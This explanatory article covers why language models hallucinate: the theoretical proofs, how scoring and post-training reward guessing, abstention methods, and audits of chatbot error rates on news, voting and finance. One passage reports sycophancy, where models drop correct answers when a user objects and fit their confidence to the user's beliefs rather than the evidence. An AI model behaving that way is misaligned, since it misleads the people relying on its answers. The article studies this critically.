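A model can also give the wrong answer even when it has learned the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit either of two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. In one of their illustrations, the question is whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may answer "Einstein" because text about relativity often mentions Einstein.

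Models from four developers answered 2,925 such questions, at different reasoning settings and without web search. When the only choices were the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of the errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts.

A second set of 500 questions was about everyday choices. The researchers give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On this set, Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

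Hu and colleagues designed these questions as traps, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They attribute the errors to frequent associations in the training text overriding rarer but decisive details. The inconsistent answers fit this explanation but don't show what happens inside the models. If they are right, repetition helps a model avoid errors about capital cities but causes errors when the usual answer is wrong.

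### False and outdated text

The proof assumes error-free training data, but real collections contain many mistakes. If nine out of ten pages about the Alder Street library wrongly give its opening year as 1912, a well-calibrated model will repeat that error about nine times in ten. Repetition makes a model more likely to learn a date, whether or not the date is correct. OpenAI notes that post-training reduces some errors of this kind, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

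Text that was true when it was written can also be false by the time someone asks a question. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes a world that doesn't change. Suppose a town has had the same mayor for twelve years and elects a new one a month before a model's knowledge cutoff. Thousands of pages name the old mayor and only a few name the new one, so the model may well give the old name. If the election comes after the cutoff, neither more repetition nor more careful fact-checking of the old pages would help.

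Unusual questions also cause errors. OpenAI gives the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" The training text may contain many similar questions with a different answer, and some models wrongly give that answer. Kalai and Vempala mention requests that have no true answer, such as one for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami". In training text, a writer rarely starts such a list and then stops to say that the elves don't exist.

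### How far the proof reaches

Besides clean data and a fixed world, the singleton formula assumes that facts are arbitrary, but many are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala give the example of sentences about what somebody had for lunch, where, when and why. If half of these sentences appeared only once in the training data, a calibrated model would be wrong about roughly half of the lunches it described. But some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and a model that learned their habits would make fewer errors. There is no statistical reason for errors about facts that follow from a rule, such as 17 being less than 252,395.

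The formula also assumes that people ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when this isn't true. That seems right if users ask about obscure people or phrase their questions in unfamiliar ways. But if they mostly ask about celebrities, the error rate could be well below 18%. The 20% singleton rate is an illustration, not a measurement of any real collection of text.

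Finally, the proof is about pretrained models, but chatbots also go through post-training, which need not keep the miscalibration term δ small. Charts reproduced in OpenAI's preprint show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A chatbot can therefore have an error rate below the floor for its pretrained version.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

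Kalai and Vempala write that their result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", despite what the title suggests. The result applies to calibrated models, and developers can give up some calibration to get fewer falsehoods.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim, which they base on a method that mathematicians call diagonalisation. List all possible models down the side of a table and all possible questions along the top, and fill in every model's answers. Then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 says, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 says, and so on. In this small example, each correct answer is the number on the diagonal plus one:

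| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Every model now gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. Better training data or a different design would not help, because the improved model is already somewhere on the list.

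Xu and colleagues' proof is sound, but it defines the "correct" answers specifically so that the models will get them wrong, and the questions need not resemble anything a person would ask. They also count any failure to give the correct answer as a hallucination. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem doesn't apply to models with access to outside knowledge, which now include any chatbot that searches the web.

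A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give users a wrong answer. Suppose people ask the first question on an endless list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that fails only on questions after the twentieth would answer wrongly about once in a million attempts. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired, even though Xu and colleagues' theorem still holds.

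But the amount of data needed may be very large. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so in the worst case the data must cover nearly everything people ask. The singleton formula implies much the same, because its floor disappears only when hardly any facts are rare.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination if the model goes on making statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and more data alone won't prevent it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but less so for arithmetic, because a model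 that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down before.

A model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer. OpenAI describes a simple system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. It never hallucinates, so hallucination isn't inevitable for every language model. But it would make a poor general assistant, and the example doesn't show how often a useful chatbot would have to decline.

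In the birthday example, a model that remembered every date it had read and abstained on the rest would make no errors, but it would leave about 20% of the questions unanswered. A calibrated model has the information to tell the birthdays it knows from those it doesn't, because it assigns a probability near 1 to a date it remembers and 1/365 to each possible date when it doesn't know the birthday. Whether a chatbot uses that difference to abstain depends on post-training, where the usual scoring rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance.

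## Why does later training leave false answers in place?

Post-training could in principle remove most invented birthdays by teaching a model to say "I don't know" when it would be guessing. Developers have had some success, and hallucination is much rarer than in early models. But chatbots still guess, and Kalai and colleagues largely blame the way developers score them.

### What a guess is worth

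Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. In OpenAI's example, a model with no information about someone's birthday guesses "September 10". The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions this model will outscore one that answers "I don't know".

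A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

In the library example, the model's favourite answer, 1912, had a probability of 0.31. If the model is well calibrated, such answers earn the following on average:

| Penalty for an error | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for a 31% guess |
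|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.38 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.76 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.90 |

Even a penalty of 0.01 points for a wrong answer would make the blind birthday guess lose points on average, since it raises the confidence threshold for guessing to about 1%. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving credit for abstaining. For example, if "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

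In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four influential leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for "I don't know", and even there a guess might score higher. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The company's newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the rest. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

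OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy score, so a lower score doesn't always stop a developer from releasing a model. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but they did not train models under different scoring systems to measure how much the scoring matters.

### Abstaining when two answers disagree

They tested whether the usual scoring would lead a developer to reject a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models from late 2025. The method has the model answer each question twice, independently, and then judge whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

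The table compares ordinary answers with those the method let through. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
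| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 10 points, and its errors fell by about two-thirds. Many users would accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors, but all four models would drop on a leaderboard that ranks them by accuracy.

The library example shows why the method loses correct answers. If the chatbot draws two years at the odds given earlier, both will be 1921 only about 5% of the time, so its accuracy falls from 22% to 5%. Both will be the same wrong year about 14% of the time, whereas a single answer is wrong 75% of the time. The method removes most errors, but the wrong year 1912 is still the answer it lets through most often.

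### Stating the scoring rule

With a penalty of 1, the method already improves results in this experiment, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. But a developer who adopts it still scores lower on every leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose including the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, the rule might be that abstaining earns 50% credit, or that only correct answers count and the model should make its best guess. The same model can then guess on one test and abstain on another, as students do in exams.

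When the researchers added such rules, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55. With no penalty, it rose from 0.71 to 0.73, whereas without a stated rule the method had lowered it by 10 points. The result changed because the rule was now never to abstain, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of comparing them. The gains in accuracy were only one or two points, and the method needs extra computing for every question, but using it would no longer lower a model's leaderboard score.

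Telling models how their answers will be marked also makes comparisons between them fairer. Without being told, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to answer every question. GPT-5-mini rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2%.

The models in the experiment were also overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions were to answer only when more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one, but it didn't rise enough to prevent these negative scores.

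### Do models follow the rule?

A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, taken from three stages of post-training. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a one-line instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold.

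Some of the models' decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should not answer it at 90%, yet on average the models did this on 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers and told them how likely it was to be correct. The models only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but the threshold still barely affected their decisions.

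Training helped only in part. Moon fine-tuned one model, OLMo 3 7B, on questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a looser 30% threshold, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 5% or fewer without it. The behavior they learned in fine-tuning depended on the wording of the prompt.

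Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model say whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability, and showed the answer only if the probability was high enough. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, this method showed 46%, 17% and 4% of answers. It clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 50%. But when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the method sometimes did worse than never answering. A developer would therefore need known answers to questions like those users ask.

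These were small models answering short factual questions, and the leading models in the SimpleQA experiment responded much more to stated thresholds. Still, anyone who adopts open rubrics should check which questions a model declines and whether its decisions follow the threshold, not just how often it abstains.

### Choosing a threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, outside a test, users rarely say how much harm an error would do. Someone who asks how many tablets to take doesn't add that the chatbot should answer only if it is 99% sure. Even a model that followed stated rules perfectly would have to infer how harmful an error would be.

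The right threshold also depends on the use. Someone preparing for a pub quiz might welcome a 31% guess at the year the library opened, but someone ordering a plaque for the building would not, so no single benchmark threshold suits both. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model, includes a "net score" that subtracts one point for each error, which sets the threshold at 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than a threshold of zero, but not right for every purpose. The size and direction of an error can matter too. For example, overstating an elevator's capacity is more dangerous than understating it.

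Too much abstention makes a chatbot less useful. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, told the model LLaMA-3-8B to express uncertainty. This removed only 5.6% of its most confident errors and lost more than a third of its correct answers. In Moon's tests, models given the added line abstained on 91% of questions, although they could answer between 35% and 61% correctly when they had to.

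A chatbot can also give its best guess and say it is a guess. "I'm not sure, but possibly 1912" would help the quiz player and warn the person with the plaque. Tests that mark every response as correct, wrong or an abstention have no suitable category for such answers, and Kalai and colleagues would like future tests to handle them.

### Ratings that favour confidence and agreement

Like scoring, human feedback can encourage false answers during post-training, because the people who compare a model's answers can't check every fact. If they tend to prefer confident answers over hedged ones, or answers that agree with the user over ones that correct the user, training will make confident and agreeable answers more likely whether or not they are true.

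*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic. A sycophantic model adjusts its confidence to fit the user's beliefs instead of the evidence. That effect of training would help explain why all 15 models in the UNESCO and UCL study gave up correct answers when a user objected. But the study tested only finished chatbots, so it can't separate the effect of ratings from habits learned in pretraining. To separate them, an experiment would have to compare copies of one model trained on different ratings.

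### New facts that damage old ones

The experimental evidence about supervised fine-tuning is firmer. If the example dialogues contain facts that the model doesn't know, it can start to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. *Stick to What You Know* lists several controlled studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts increased hallucination.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. They sorted simple questions, such as what the capital of a state is, by whether the model always or never answered them correctly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy on these test facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the format of the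 questions, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. There was no such fall when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly damage stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. They taught models invented facts using two kinds of name. After learning that a made-up city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had codes like "Loc_fcfb42" instead, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The experiment tested two other possible explanations, that this kind of training teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows and that the model runs out of room to store facts, but neither would produce this difference.

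The error count included only facts that the model had known before. Training on unfamiliar facts might still teach it to invent answers to questions it could never answer, which is a separate problem.

Developers can largely avoid this damage. One remedy is to keep an earlier copy of the model and penalise the new version for departing from the copy's probabilities. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a real collection of instructions and answers, lowered a small model's accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points, while fine-tuning with the remedy raised it by 3.1 points. These experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, so the effect may differ in size in leading chatbots.

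### Confidence after post-training

How well a model abstains depends on how well it estimates its own chance of being right, and post-training can distort that estimate. Huang and colleagues tested five open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Before post-training, each model made between 38 and 104 of these confident errors. Afterwards, each made between 560 and 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase.

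Part of the increase came from the prompt format, because the finished assistants received the questions as chats and the pretrained models did not. When three of the assistants got the same bare prompts as their pretrained versions, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the rise, but in LLaMA-3-8B the chat format explains most of it. Removing that format cut the model's confident errors from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the pretrained version.

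The method that compares two answers would also miss many of these errors. When the researchers asked the finished assistants the same questions ten more times, 68% of the confident errors recurred with the same false name or fact.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem partly to direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Let *m* measure how far training has widened the gap between the log probabilities of the two answers. The loss for the pair is ln(1 + e^−*m*), which is 0.127 when *m* is 2 and 0.018 when *m* is 4. It keeps falling as *m* grows but never reaches zero. Training can therefore always lower the loss by widening the gap, even when the model knows nothing about the subject.

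Their remedy caps *m*, and sets the cap lower where the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, a Mistral model made 2,409 confident errors with the ordinary method and 1,559 with the cap. After one pass, the figures were 1,630 and 1,591, so the cap mainly prevents the harm from training on the same pairs many times.

Post-training methods differ in how they affect a model's confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared several methods on one small model, using the same data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 13.5 after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers makes models more overconfident in mathematics, although they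 were already badly overconfident.

The reliability of a model's confidence also depends on when it is measured. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence after reasoning was a good guide to which answers to trust. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are too confident when they assess their own answers.

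Post-training may exaggerate a model's confidence without destroying its information about which answers are likely to be right. Moon found that training on preferences raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the model's probabilities with a single temperature setting removed nearly all of this increase. On open questions, however, Huang and colleagues found that disagreement among a model's repeated answers helped to tell right from wrong before post-training, but was hardly better than chance afterwards.

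### Wrong answers from models that know the facts

Some errors would remain even if a model could identify exactly which facts it had learned. When Hu and colleagues tested models on pairs of similar scientists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong one in 24% of cases on a low reasoning setting. In 61% of those errors, it had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Training it to abstain on unfamiliar facts would not have prevented those errors.

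More reasoning helped some models much more than others. With reasoning set to high, Claude's error rate fell to 6%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt worked far better. Six of the eight combinations of model and setting then made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

Hu and colleagues blame these errors on strong associations. These can't be a simple preference for famous names, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They would have to be more specific, such as an association between a scientist and a prize or a university. The researchers could not check how often such pairs appeared in the models' training data because they had no access to it.

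## How often are current chatbots wrong?

In tests published since late 2025, the share of chatbot answers judged faulty ranges from about one in ten to more than half. Testers ask different questions, disagree about what counts as an error, and don't all let the chatbot search the web. The same answers can also produce very different percentages, depending on whether the tester divides the errors by all the questions or only some of them.

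### One set of answers, three scores

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, measures how much factual knowledge a model has stored in its weights. The questions are difficult and cover subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The firm publishes three results for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
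- The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. Abstentions count as zero, so the score can run from −100 to 100.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Those include the questions it declined and the ones it answered only partly.

In December 2026 the leader was Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, the setting that makes it reason the most before answering. It had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was about 57%, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right.

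About 13% of the answers the model gave were wrong (12 out of 91, if it declined all the remaining questions). This rate is closer than either figure above to what a user asking such questions would experience.

Other models behave very differently when they lack the right answer. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both had hallucination rates of about 4%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

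A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers more questions correctly, since it can get one by declining to answer. The third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8%, belongs to a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B. The published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort answered no more than about 66% of the questions correctly. Because it made few errors, a higher share would have given it a net score above 64, the lowest of the top three, which all belong to Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort settings. So it gave fewer correct answers than Claude, but it was wrong on less than 4% of all questions.

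Learning more can even raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose an earlier model made as many errors as Claude Fable 5.2 but declined far more questions:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented earlier model | 50 | 12 | 38 | 38 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |

The second model is better for nearly every purpose. Its rate is higher only because it correctly answers 29 questions that the first model declined, which removes them from the denominator.

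### A year of improvement

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark that had 6,000 questions on 42 topics when it appeared in November 2025. It reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13 and an accuracy of 53%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Only four of the 40 models tested by then scored above zero.

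Those figures imply that the best model of late 2025 was wrong on about 40% of the questions, compared with 12% for the best model a year later. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, which lowered most models' scores. Since the newer models faced a harder test, the improvement is probably larger than the scores suggest.

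At first, models gained knowledge without becoming more cautious. Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but The Decoder reports a hallucination rate of 88% for both. Since then, some developers have also reduced guessing. The lowest hallucination rate at the launch was between 26% and 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the lowest is now 4%. The removal of easy questions should affect this comparison less, because the hallucination rate excludes questions a model answers correctly.

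These gains are unlikely to come from training on the benchmark's own questions. The firm has published a tenth of the questions and keeps the rest private. In October 2026 it compared 86 models' net scores on the two sets and found them on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

### Questions about the news

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how well chatbots with web search answer questions about current news, which a benchmark of stored knowledge can't measure. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led the study. The broadcasters chose 30 questions based on what their audiences search for and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

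The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of the assistants' answers. Significant issues were those that materially affected the answer, such as inaccuracies that could mislead a reader. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. Inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%.

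Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of problems with its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues at similar rates, between 18% and 22% of answers.

The rate of problems also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants sometimes got even simple facts wrong when those facts had changed. Three named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of them, Copilot, also gave the date of his death.

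The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over six months. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which may hide some of the improvement. But the second round probably had fewer questions about developing stories, which are hard for assistants.

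The broadcasters that ran the study have an interest in its result, because chatbots use their reporting and may draw readers away from it, and the EBU wants regulators to act. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that the journalists rated, before the study came out in October 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the same figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

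Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a separate study of newer models. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting for six regions and put them to six chatbots that could search the web. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong, or about 12%. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Stanford HAI, an AI research centre at Stanford University, paid for part of the work.

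Multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers had chatbots answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. With a drop that size, a system that gets 95% of multiple-choice questions right would get about one answer in five wrong instead of one in twenty.

Small mistakes in the question reduced accuracy more. The researchers took four days of questions about the United States and Canada and changed one detail in each, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Accuracy for the four leading models had been between 88% and 96%, but it fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

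### Questions about voting

The election audit that found Muse Spark giving the wrong Election Day covered 2,400 answers. In June 2026, the non-profit ISD asked six models 20 questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. It tested the models that free users get, but accessed five of the six through developer interfaces rather than the public apps. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary questions about how to vote, and five contained false or misleading claims.

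For the ordinary questions, ISD compared each answer with a reference its staff had compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, while 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Muse Spark worst, with 61%.

In Spanish, 55% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. All six models did worse than in English. GPT-5.5 fell by 7 percentage points and Muse Spark by more than 20. Most of the overall decline came from answers that were accurate but incomplete. The Spanish answers weren't shorter than the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

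A model could also give a rule correctly in one answer and omit it from another. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked directly about the digits, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits nine times and the signature check only four times. A test that asked only narrow questions would miss most of these omissions.

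ISD chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be across the country. It also collected only one answer to each question from each model in each language. Small differences between models may therefore be due to chance.

In ISD's election audit, the chatbots refuted 91% of false claims in English and 89% in Spanish, a much better result than in the Stanford study. But ISD used recurring claims, many of which journalists had already debunked, while the Stanford researchers invented new errors that no fact checker had written about. The chatbots did worse on ISD's vaguer claims. Only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina.

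An earlier audit published by the States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers that chatbots gave about elections between late 2025 and early 2026. It found some improvement over that period, but the chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

### Questions about health and money

In a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek on medical questions, a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic" (Houston, 2026, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*). That label describes how serious a fault is, so the figure is not a count of all wrong answers.

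The highest error rate comes from finance. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) reported that leading models made mistakes on 57% of questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt. Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, which could lose business if people asked chatbots instead.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn tested 18 models on 121 questions, running each question five times. The 17 models that were still current failed 57% of the time on average. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, a paid model, did best, failing 39% of the time. The average failure rate was 88% on hard questions, which combined several tax rules and needed precise figures.

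To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that the graders required. This is hard even for a well-informed model. If an answer needs eight items and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, its chance of passing is 0.9⁸, or 43%, the same as the average pass rate in the study.

Professional Adviser's headline *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) is misleading if readers take "inaccurate" to mean "false", because most of the failures were omissions. Of the failures, 18.4% left out a figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Only 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers) involved an invented rule, and another 2.3% of failures involved outdated guidance.

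### Why the figures disagree

These audits' results differ much less when false statements are counted separately from omissions and poor sourcing. The table separates these categories as far as the published figures allow. For finance, the middle column covers every failure that wasn't an omission.

| Audit | Wrong or outdated information | All the faults it counted |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, news | 20% | 45% |
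| ISD, voting, in English | 12% | 29% |
| ISD, voting, in Spanish | 18% | 45% |
| Saturn, finance | About 25% | 57% |

The narrower definition cuts each figure by more than half. It isn't the right one for every purpose, since a voter needs to know the deadline and a reader checking a claim needs a source that supports it. But the numbers in the right-hand column don't measure how often chatbots make false statements.

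The remaining differences partly reflect how hard the questions are. Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions because easy ones would no longer distinguish the models. A model with a 12% error rate on such a test could easily have a lower rate on the questions most people ask, but the rate could also be higher if people ask about recent events or local rules that the model never learned.

The benchmark and the audits also tested different models. The benchmark's leading score comes from a model running at maximum effort, whereas the news and election audits tested what people get for free. Those audits also take months to grade and publish, because people have to check long answers. None of the audits described here that list their models tested Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The audits' error rates are better evidence of what users encountered at the time than of what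 the best models can do now.

### What search fixes

Results on same-day news are good evidence that search helps. The best systems in the Stanford study chose the correct answer to about 95% of multiple-choice questions about that morning's BBC stories, which no model could have learned in training. Guessing can't explain a score that high. When a chatbot found a page with the right information, it almost always gave the right answer.

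Most of the errors occurred because the chatbot didn't find a page with the right information. In 39% of them, the search turned up nothing relevant enough. In another 33%, the chatbot used a page on the same subject that gave different facts. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot asked for this figure found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

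Accuracy was only 79% for Hindi questions, against 89% to 91% for the other five regions. The models can read Hindi well, but their searches often led to English pages, which helps explain the gap. The source they cited most for Hindi questions was English Wikipedia. According to Stanford HAI, the use of American servers may have made this problem worse. The test was based on BBC reporting, and the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its articles, so chatbots whose developers respect those restrictions are at a disadvantage.

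The election audit suggests the same. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. ISD thinks the models probably hadn't searched in those cases. But searching was left to the models, which may have searched less often on certain kinds of question. A firmer estimate of the effect of search would require asking the same questions with search on and off, which neither audit did.

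Citing more sources did not make answers more accurate. On the ordinary voting questions, the two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources (867), and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cited the most (2,648).

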